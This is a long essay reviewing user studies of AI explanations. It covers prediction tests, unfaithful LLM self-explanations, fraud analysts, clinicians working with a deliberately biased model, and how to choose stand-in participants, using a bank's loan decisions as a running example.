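New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds, and the versions with the most concepts took around 20 seconds longer than those with the fewest. An extra line added only about 1 second, and the longest sets of rules added around 10 seconds. Repeating terms had no clear effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they named it and defined it separately, which surprised the researchers. If this carries over to loans, a guide for officers should use the phrase "debts above a third of income" wherever it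 applies instead of defining the term "overextended" in a box.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer over the harder rules and still got them right. A tester who recorded only the scores would have missed the difference. Difficulty ratings, however, closely followed response times, which supports using rating questions. This support may be weak, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish faster and may have rated slow questions as hard for that reason.

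The exclusions limit what a bank can learn from this. More than half of the recruits were excluded from the analysis, and those who remained could already handle logical rules, but a bank can't exclude the applicants who find its letter difficult.

### When the explanation is partly wrong

Lage and colleagues' participants could read the actual rules, but most explanations only approximate what a model does. Baer and colleagues tested how accurate an explanation must be for people to learn from it. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting any data.

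The researchers recruited 200 people with university degrees through Prolific and showed them a series of jagged curves. Participants predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Since the rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, people needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to know where to look. The researchers generated the curves and classes themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be and could make it worse by a set amount. One group saw the highlight in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch.

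Each person made 20 practice predictions and saw the AI's answer after each one. Then came 20 test predictions with the answers withheld.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | People | Average test score | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the two groups with the worst explanations learned almost nothing. Both did clearly worse than the group with correct explanations. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2.

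Of the 51 people given correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others scored close to guessing. In the two worst groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Even perfectly correct explanations therefore left many well-educated people unable to predict the system, which the average of 69% does not show.

The ratings were more favorable than the test scores. In the two worst groups, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct explanations. Ratings rose with test scores only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then the link was weak to moderate. This supports testing people instead of asking them whether they understand, at least when nobody is sure how good the explanation is.

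Every group saw a highlight, so the study has no control condition in the sense used here, and the gain formula doesn't apply. People in the 55% group might have done just as badly with no highlight, or the misplaced highlight might have drawn them away from the right stretch.

Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers who were shown correct explanations, only 12 named the right rule. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words, and others may have found a habit that worked without understanding why, but their prediction scores cannot distinguish the two.

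The problem is worse when people learn a wrong explanation well. If the bank's explanation gives debts as the cause when the real cause is a poor postcode, an officer who learns it perfectly can pass the test and still believe something false about the model.

The tester can reduce this risk by including cases where the two accounts disagree, such as applicants with small debts in poor postcodes. The officer will get these wrong even though she has learned what the bank taught her, so it helps to mark each answer twice, once against the model's output and once against what the explanation implies. If her answers fit the explanation but not the model, the explanation is at fault. If they fit neither, she has probably not understood the explanation. The tester can only choose such cases if somebody already suspects that postcode matters, so a prediction test does not replace checking the explanation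 against the model.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in plain words, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind the answer. In a moral dilemma described by Mayne and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive straight on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted the opposite. In their experiments, other language models tried to predict a model's answers from its explanations. The explanations helped on the whole, but between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer.

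In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 student volunteers, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, most of whom used language models frequently. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4, by then an old model), and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out the robot's next answer, guessed yes or no, and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation.

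The instructions told participants to guess the robot's answer, even if they thought it was wrong, so that they wouldn't confuse predicting the system with answering correctly. Participants also had to choose an answer every time. If they had no idea, they were to give the lowest confidence rating and write that they were guessing. A bank could copy both rules.

The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. With so few people, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. Greater confidence with hardly any improvement in accuracy is a problem for anyone who has to decide when to trust the system.

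The wording of the follow-up questions mattered far more than the explanations. When the follow-up changed a word such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without any explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and the explanation raised this only to 40%. A tester could make the same system look predictable or baffling by choosing different questions, so the results of two tests can be compared only if they use similar questions.

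The written comments help to explain the small gain. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when it was convincing but irrelevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the robot would call police work dangerous.

An explanation can also make predictions more accurate without revealing anything about the system. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether one language model's step-by-step reasoning helped predict the answers of other models, again with a language model as the predictor. The reasoning improved predictions of its own model by 24 points and predictions of the other models by about 18. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, which would have helped predict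 any competent model. An explanation that mentions a recent rise in defaults might improve the loan officer's predictions in the same way. Testers can check for this by giving some participants the same explanation and asking them to predict a different model's answers.

### Predicting a self-driving car

In September 2026, *Nature* published a study by Kenny and colleagues, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, built a component that translates the car's internal computation into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The route planner then has to use those concepts, so the explanation helps determine the car's behaviour.

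According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers first tested the system in a robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver ready to take over if something went wrong. In larger online studies that followed, people without expertise predicted what a car would do in real situations recorded in Las Vegas. The system's explanations made the safety driver's predictions more accurate in surprising situations and significantly improved the online participants' predictions.

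Someone can make correct predictions for the wrong reason. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, who works at Motional and was one of the study's senior authors, describes a car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed that the cone was the cause, and would have scored full marks on a forward simulation test with the cone in place. But the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The counterfactual question "Will it stop if we take the cone away?" exposed an error that forward simulation would have missed.

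In the other episode, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The driver then saw from the display that it had not, and became more careful around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, because a backup braking system had been stopping the car. Both stories come from an experienced driver in an experimental car, and from organisations with an interest in the method, so they are better as illustrations than as measurements.

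Predicting what the car will do is a large part of a safety driver's job, so a prediction test suits that job well. Other people may need a different skill. A loan officer could predict every one of the model's refusals and still not know which are unfair. A loan applicant doesn't need to predict the model's decisions about other people. Buçinca and colleagues also found evidence in 2020 that these skills differ, since results on a prediction task did not carry over to decisions that people made with an AI's help.

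Baer and colleagues reply that prediction is a minimum requirement. They argue that if an explanation cannot help people predict a simple system under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve real decisions. This is plausible for decisions that depend on knowing how the system usually behaves, such as when to overrule it, but less convincing for decisions about a single case. An officer who sees that a recorded income of €3,000 counted heavily against an applicant who earns €30,000 can correct the typing error without being able to predict anything else the model does.

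The objection is therefore mostly about which task question to use. The tester can ask the officer to spot errors in a realistic mix of good and bad decisions. For the applicant, the variant of counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim described is closer to what she needs. She names a change that she thinks would turn the refusal into an approval, and the tester runs the model to see if she is right.

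## The case for testing only the intended users at their real work

On the strictest view, an explanation should be tested only on its intended users at their real work, because it is good for a particular person doing a particular job. A bank should therefore have its own loan officers decide on applications with and without the explanation, and see whether they decide better with it. A prediction test leaves out the conditions they work under. A loan officer taking one has time to think, and nobody loses money if she gets an answer wrong. At work she has a queue of applications, knows things about local employers that the model doesn't take into account, and has to answer for bad loans.

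In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues object to testing whether people can predict a model's output, because that is rarely anyone's job. They want experiments to use the real task, a measure of success that matters to the organisation, and real data, however messy. They also want participants who already do the work, with enough cases and the right comparisons to isolate what the explanation adds.

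Clinicians' accounts support the idea that an explanation's value depends on the situation. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 critical-care clinicians in Australia valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar cases, when the explanations were clear, plausible and actionable. They also cared how well the tool fitted their workflow. An explanation that helps with an unusual patient may only be a distraction with a routine one, and a tester who picks only interesting cases will miss this.

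### How to run the test

The bank first has to decide what counts as a better decision. If it only counts correct decisions, a bad loan of €30,000 is no worse than turning away one good customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who studied credit card fraud at an online shop, used a measure of money instead:

dollar regret = value lost through wrong decisions / value if every decision were right

They valued a legitimate purchase at four times its price, because a satisfied customer would probably spend another three times as much later. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its price. Blocking a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its price, since half the blocked customers would not pay another way (0.5) and one in ten would take their future business elsewhere (0.1 × 3).

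Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If she approves all 100, she is right 85% of the time, and her regret is 15 × $300 / (85 × $400), or 13%. A colleague who catches ten of the frauds but blocks 15 good purchases is right only 80% of the time. His regret is (5 × $300 + 15 × $80) / (85 × $400), or 8%, so the shop should prefer him.

The result depends on the weights, and Amarasinghe and colleagues set theirs after the experiment, using sales data and the analysts' advice. Agreeing on the weights beforehand would be safer, because nobody would know yet which ones favour the explanation. Even then, one formula may not capture what the staff are trying to do. The analysts said that managers often change their goals, for example during the Black Friday sales.

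Next, the tester collects past cases that are new to the participants and have known outcomes, in the same mix as at work. A balanced mix suits prediction tests, but in a test of real work it makes the task different from the participants' job.

The participants then work under at least three conditions, which *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) sets out as stages. They see the data alone, then the data with the model's score, then both with an explanation. The second stage is the control condition, and Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of five anaesthetists for leaving it out. The anaesthetists recognised the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than on their own, but the model's prediction alone might have produced that improvement.

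The tester assigns cases to conditions at random and records time as well as accuracy, because the benefit of an explanation has to justify the time it takes to read. Jesus and colleagues also gave about an eighth of the cases to every participant, to see whether explanations made participants agree with each other more. Afterwards, it helps to interview the participants about how they used the explanations and whether the test felt like their real work.

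### The fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues ran their test with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases that the shop's model could not confidently approve or reject. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three feature attribution methods. Each explanation showed the six features that had influenced the model most, in red if they suggested fraud and green if they suggested the opposite.

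With the data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time. Adding the score cut this to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin, and with explanations it was between 57% and 60%. Explanations therefore seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost by adding the score, although accuracy with any of them didn't differ significantly from accuracy with the score alone. The analysts took about 60 seconds per purchase with the data, 45 with the score and 43 to 50 with an explanation.

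But half of the 1,300 purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review. People who expect the usual rate will approve too many purchases. The analysts also had to approve or decline every purchase, whereas at work they could refer doubtful ones to a senior colleague.

Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected both problems and ran the experiment again with the same three analysts and 500 purchases per condition. They added two placebo conditions, one where the explanation listed random features and one where it listed irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

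| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

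None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions, measured by regret or accuracy, compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made them significantly slower. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition, so accuracy is not very informative when fraud is rare.

The score saved time, mostly by reducing referrals. The researchers added ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst referred to a senior colleague, and the share of purchases referred fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Explanations, by contrast, added time, mostly because the analysts themselves took longer.

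The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with one of the three real explanations. They were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest regret, though the difference in regret could be due to chance. The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones, since they rated the available information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, but their decisions were no worse with the bad ones.

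This is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a small one. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% to 41% with explanations, a seemingly serious drop that was not statistically significant. All three analysts went through the conditions in roughly the same order, so practice may have contributed to the time the score appeared to save, but it can't explain why they slowed down when explanations were added. Unlike at work, they received no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth following.

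The interviews suggested reasons for the result. One analyst worked faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another checked each one carefully. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier purchases. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023 the medical journal *JAMA* published an experiment by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues that tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is faulty, which the fraud experiments had not tested. It was also much larger, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

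Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the part of the X-ray that the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant things such as low bone density, so the clinicians who saw them had evidence that the model was faulty.

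| | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which was not a significant difference. The data were consistent with anything from a further loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so heatmaps may help somewhat but are unlikely to recover the full loss. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over a bone has to work out that the model is using age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

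These were intended users, but they were not at their real work. They couldn't examine the patient or order another test, and nobody's health depended on the answer. Clinicians at the bedside might have caught more of the errors, or fewer if they had a full ward to look after.

### Recent medical trials

Later evidence is also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 45 studies up to May 2025 in which at least 30 health professionals had used an AI's advice. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The others were surveys or laboratory simulations,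 and in 12 the researchers had written or controlled the "AI" advice.

A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

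A hospital in Shanghai has put into use a system that recommends insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes and lets clinicians click to see the ten factors that mattered most. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested it with eight clinicians and 40 patient records. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose significantly more accurate doses, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident.

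A test with only junior staff would have made the system look better than it is for the hospital as a whole. But with only eight people, the split between juniors and seniors could reflect a few individuals. The explanations may also be unfaithful to the model, because specialists and engineers adjusted the explanation method until its results agreed with medical common sense. If the model had a medically absurd reason for a dose, the explanation might hide it.

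### Many methods, few tests at work

Even researchers who do question people rarely run studies this close to real work. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, examined 607 papers with user studies. They found that most of the studies were far removed from real users and settings, and that they often lacked reproducibility, baselines, placebo explanations and discussion of limitations. They argue that explainable AI exists to meet people's needs, so formal measures can't establish its value, and they want conferences and journals to give more credit for good user studies.

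Placebos matter most when a study finds a benefit. If loan officers decide better with an explanation, they may have learned something from it or just slowed down because they had more to read. A placebo explanation with random features would separate these two effects. Neither the *JAMA* experiment nor the neurosurgeons' study, as described, included one.

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to researchers producing methods faster than they settle what an explanation is, what it is for and how to tell whether it works. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 11% as including a user study. The 11% is rough, because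 they disagreed with about one in eight of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

Srinivas (2026) recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the organisers of a 2023 workshop on explainable AI in practice asked specifically for applications but received surprisingly few. One that stood out used explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing.

One objection is that methods often come before theory. Deep learning worked long before anyone could explain why, and explanation methods might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since its predictions kept getting better, and that explainability has none. This is the strongest part of their case. Testing the intended users at their real work could supply such a signal, at least for one job at a time.

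People who use the methods are more positive. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, also by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about three-quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately. But 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more likely to respond. The fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations too, so enthusiasm from people who haven't measured the effect on their decisions is weak evidence that explanations help.

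### Costs and replies

Experts' time is scarce. *SoK* (2022) reviews explainable machine learning for computer security. Only 14% of the papers it covers had a user study, and the median study had eight participants. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) recall in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that the fraud analysts had to take time from their regular work.

Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations without the experts first and saving the experts for the best candidates. One way is to train a second model to do the analyst's job from what the analyst would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't make this model better at spotting fraud, it probably contains little useful information. Chen and Talwalkar do not offer this as a replacement for testing people. The screening can overrate an explanation, because the model may use patterns that no analyst would notice.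 It can also underrate one that doesn't help the model but would have drawn a tired analyst's attention to the right line.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) describes such a screening for the fraud task. LIME did worse than the other two methods in one version of the simulation, and its features matched the analysts' idea of fraud slightly less well. LIME also had the highest regret in the experiment with real analysts. The agreement between the screening and the experiment is encouraging, but the differences between the three methods were small.

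Small samples are a harder problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues reply that their three analysts were the partner organisation's whole team for this work, and that they randomised purchases instead of people. This is a good answer for the shop, which wanted to know about its own staff, but testing a thousand more purchases would still show nothing about any other analyst. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 participants for that reason, and excluded 222 of the papers they read in full for having too few. A bank with six loan officers can still run a useful test as long as it doesn't apply the results to other banks.

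Testing intended users at their real work does require many cases. Jesus and colleagues calculated that they would need 300 purchases per explanation to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about nine times as many, or 2,700, because the number required grows with the square of the precision. At a minute each, that is 45 hours of an analyst's time for every explanation tested.

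Some systems need testing before they have any users. If people already do the job without the system, they can try the system on past cases in a copy of their usual software, as the fraud analysts did, so no real customer is at risk. This makes the test somewhat less realistic. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer purchases to review. If the job doesn't exist yet, there are no intended users to recruit, and the tester has to wait for a small pilot.

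The view is also easier to apply to the loan officer than to the applicant. The bank can score the hundreds of decisions an officer makes, but an applicant receives one refusal and does no work with the system that anyone could observe. The bank could check whether applicants who received an explanation were more likely to be approved the next time, but that would take months and would miss applicants who gave up or went to another bank.

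## The case for questioning people with a similar background

If a bank tests its refusal letter only on applicants it has refused, it will discover the letter's faults after they have done harm. Some applicants may already have given up on a loan they could have had by paying off a small debt. People with a similar background, the fallback in the 2021 syllabus, can read the letter before any applicant does, and they are usually cheaper and easier to find.

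The argument for using stand-ins is that much of what makes an explanation hard to follow would trouble almost anyone. A sentence with two negatives is hard for both a refused applicant and a passer-by, and neither can make sense of a chart without labels. In Userfocus' *When a good participant is hard to find*, the usability consultant David Travis says economy passengers can test the seat controls in an airliner's first class, because they have much the same physical and mental abilities as wealthier passengers. But if people who know nothing about the law tested an app for barristers, they would stumble over terms that every barrister knows, and the developers would waste time fixing problems that real users don't have. Travis calls these false positives. Stand-ins can also miss a problem that real users will have, a false negative, which is usually worse for the bank because the fault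 then goes out in the letter.

### Matching papers to peer reviewers

At a scientific conference, a senior academic called a meta-reviewer decides who will review each submitted paper. Software first shortlists candidates by scoring how closely their past publications resemble the paper. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether highlighting parts of those publications helps the meta-reviewer choose. Some of the team had worked on the fraud experiment and knew how hard it was to get experts' time. Chen and Talwalkar recall that this time the team began with substitutes for both the experts and the task.

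The researchers recruited 275 US adults through Prolific, 271 of whom passed the attention checks. Each participant read short news summaries and had three minutes to pick which of three articles each one summarised. The software's similarity score appeared beside every article. The material was ordinary news, so participants didn't need scientific expertise. Twelve of the 16 questions were hard, with three articles on the same topic that differed only in small details. On those questions, the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, which is no better than guessing.

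Participants in the control condition, who saw the scores but no highlights, got 46.6% of the hard questions right. Those who saw highlights from SHAP, which had also failed to help the fraud analysts, got 35.2%. Those given an automatic summary of each article got 36.7% and were slower. The researchers' own method, designed for this task, highlighted the sentences closest in meaning to those in the summary. It raised accuracy to 58.6% and cut the average time from about 42 seconds to 33. Most participants in every group said the highlights had helped, including the groups that did worse with them.

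The study needed few resources to show that SHAP was a poor candidate. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight the detail that set the right article apart, a rise in river levels after a volcanic eruption. Highlights that draw attention away from the important passage would probably hinder a professor too.

The researchers' own method is less certain to succeed in real peer review. When a summary fitted more than one article, they had added a detail found only in the right one, which suits a method that looks for matching sentences. A meta-reviewer has to judge whether someone is competent to review a paper, and several candidates may be. Kim and colleagues therefore call their task a "first-pass test" and planned to try the method next in more realistic peer review.

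### What has to be similar

No stand-in resembles the intended users in every way, so the tester has to know which differences matter. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of medical devices, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), treats two groups of users as distinct if they would do different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with it. By the same reasoning, a difference between a stand-in and a user matters if it could change the answer to the tester's question.

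Knowledge of the field often affects what explanation people need. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that people who know a field well need less explanation of a single output, because they can judge the case from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. Novices also want the concepts explained. A lay person standing in for a loan officer might therefore praise a definition of "debt-to-income ratio" that the officer would find a nuisance. An officer standing in for an applicant would not notice that the letter never defines the term.

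Knowledge of AI is separate from knowledge of the subject area, since a doctor may know nothing about AI and a programmer nothing about medicine. Someone who has studied machine learning knows that "debts: −14 points" describes what the model did and does not prove that debts make people default. They may also look for systematic errors that most applicants would not think of. Computer science students are easy to recruit but poor stand-ins for the public whenever the test involves working out how the model behaves.

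Reading level and language matter for anything in writing. An applicant who left school at 16 or who is reading in a second language may get a question about the letter wrong even if a stand-in with a degree answers it correctly. Country matters too. FDA wants participants in tests of devices for the American market to live in the United States, because units of measurement, clinical practice and the way people understand instructions differ elsewhere. A bank has the same reason not to test its letter on people who have only borrowed under another country's rules.

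Being familiar with a task takes more than knowing the field. A trainee barrister knows the law but, as Travis points out, has not yet learned which shortcuts and compromises are acceptable in practice. Similarly, a trainee loan officer might read every line of an explanation that an experienced officer would skim.

### People whom samples leave out

Disability can affect answers to every kind of question, because people who cannot perceive an explanation cannot answer anything about it. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations of explanations with users. Only one included people who reported a visual impairment, and the other 78 reported no participants with any disability. Yet the two methods tested most often, SHAP and LIME, usually present their results as charts.

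Peixoto and colleagues then built a prototype that forecasts traffic and works with a screen reader, which reads out what is on the screen. Six accessibility experts, some of them with sight loss, mainly recommended adding a written description to each explanation. The researchers did so and invited people with sight loss to try the revised prototype. Ten signed up and four came, but one of them had to leave because of technical problems.

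Of the three who remained, one still struggled with the detailed SHAP explanation despite the added description. Another said that the information in a table was readable but that its significance was often unclear to someone who is completely blind. All three thought that the simpler explanations gave them a better overall understanding. Three people are too few to show what blind users in general prefer, and Peixoto and colleagues call the findings preliminary. But the session revealed problems that the experts' main recommendation had not fixed, and sighted stand-ins would probably have missed them.

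The three participants stood in for the prototype's intended user, a traffic manager. The researchers had invented one called Caroline, who has been blind since birth, and they recruited participants for their sight loss rather than for experience of managing traffic. Three of the four discussion questions were about what Caroline would find difficult, need or prefer. Stand-ins may guess wrongly about somebody else, so it is safer to ask them what they understood themselves.

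### Stakes and conflicting results

How hard people try depends partly on what they stand to lose. Paid online participants often want to finish quickly. A refused applicant may read the same letter several times, or be too upset to take it in.

Ziadeh and Knoche think that such differences help to explain why studies of explanations contradict each other. They examined, among other things, automation bias, the tendency to follow an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement:

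- Among the studies that found it, five had recruited people on Mechanical Turk for decisions in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two more had experts do something outside their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic.
- Another three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of the bias.
- All four studies that found no such bias used experts on tasks from their own work.

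This pattern is suggestive, but Ziadeh and Knoche looked for it after the results were known and did not test it. The experts doing realistic tasks had more knowledge and more at stake than the online participants, so the comparison cannot show which made them more careful. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder and may by itself lead them to rely on the AI.

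Poor reporting makes this difficult to resolve. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche compared had tested a system on the experts it was meant for. Most did not fully report participants' expertise, and most of those that measured it had asked people to rate their own. Ziadeh and Knoche want every study to report participants' knowledge of the field, of data analysis and of AI, with objective evidence such as education, job, years of experience and certificates. They concede that even this evidence may not reflect what a person knows. Still, a reader who knows that a study used students can at least judge how far its results apply to loan officers.

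Which similarities matter most depends on the question. The following is a rough guide:

| What the tester wants to know | What stand-ins most need to share with users | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read and follow the explanation? | Reading level, language, disabilities, knowledge of the field | What they stand to lose |
| Are people satisfied with it, and do they trust the system? | What they stand to lose, knowledge of the field | Familiarity with the task |
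| Can people predict the system's output? | Knowledge of the field and of AI, reading level | What they stand to lose, if they are paid for correct answers |
| Can people spot the system's errors? | Knowledge of the field, familiarity with the task | Age, unless it affects eyesight or memory |
| Do people follow the system when they should? | Almost everything, especially what they stand to lose | Little |

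Stand-ins are therefore most useful for the first question and least useful for the last. Disabilities matter in every row if they affect how people perceive or use the explanation.

### The usual candidates

| Stand-in | What they get right | What they get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | They know the concepts and vocabulary of the job | They lack experience and do not know the usual shortcuts |
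| Retired practitioners | They have handled many real cases | Their picture of the job may be out of date, and their eyesight may be worse |
| Staff in a related job | They know the workplace and some of the vocabulary | They know less about the decision itself |
| Paid online participants | They are plentiful and can resemble the general public | They have little at stake and tend to hurry |
| Students | They know the theory if they study the field | They have little practice, and often read better than the public |
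| The developers' colleagues | They are available at once | They know the system and expect too little of it |

Much of this case comes from Travis, whose advice rests on long practice in usability testing, not on experiments. Travis considers colleagues almost always unsuitable, because they know why the designers made each compromise and tend to forgive it. New recruits are a possible exception, since they don't yet know the product's history. They may be reluctant to criticise their new employer, so the tester should tell them that the purpose of the test is to gather criticism.

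FDA's rule depends instead on the stage of testing. While a device is in development, the manufacturer's employees may take part in tests, although FDA warns that they may be too familiar with the device or hesitate to give honest opinions. They should not take part in the final validation test, which has to show that people can use the finished device safely. The only exception is for rare cases in which all the users are necessarily employees, such as specialised service staff. A bank that followed this rule could test a draft letter on its own staff but could not use them to validate the final version. Its loan officers could take part in the final test of the officers' display because they are its intended users, but the team that built the model could not.

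### What FDA expects of participants

For the final test, the FDA considers it most important that participants represent the intended users. If a device has distinct groups of users, such as health professionals and lay people, or adults and children, the manufacturer should test each group separately. The sample should also include people whose disease limits their abilities. Diabetes, for example, can damage eyesight and nerves, so a test of a device for managing it should include people with those problems. If the manufacturer decides not to accommodate them, the labelling should state clearly which abilities a user needs.

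These recommendations are not legally binding. FDA issued a revised version, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August 2026. According to Research Collective, which advises device makers, the revision updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed an appendix on report structure. None of these changes concerns who may take part. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms FDA still expects representative users from each distinct population.

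Some users are very hard to recruit. In *Substituting Proxy Participants for Actual Intended Users in Human Factors Validation Testing*, Min (2025) explains how a manufacturer can try to justify stand-ins to the FDA, which is generally reluctant to accept them. The manufacturer has to explain why it cannot reach the real users, document its attempts to recruit them, and give evidence that the stand-ins are similar enough. One of Min's examples is a device for people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually appears after 60. Older people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another lung disease, could stand in for them because they are of similar age, also have trouble breathing, and may also use oxygen therapy.

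Min also suggests, much less convincingly, that a healthy teenager might stand in for one with type 1 diabetes, because any teenager could develop the disease. A teenager who has lived with diabetes for years has learned things about blood sugar and injections that a healthy one has not. By the same argument, a bank could use almost any adult as a stand-in for a refused applicant, since almost anybody might apply for a loan one day.

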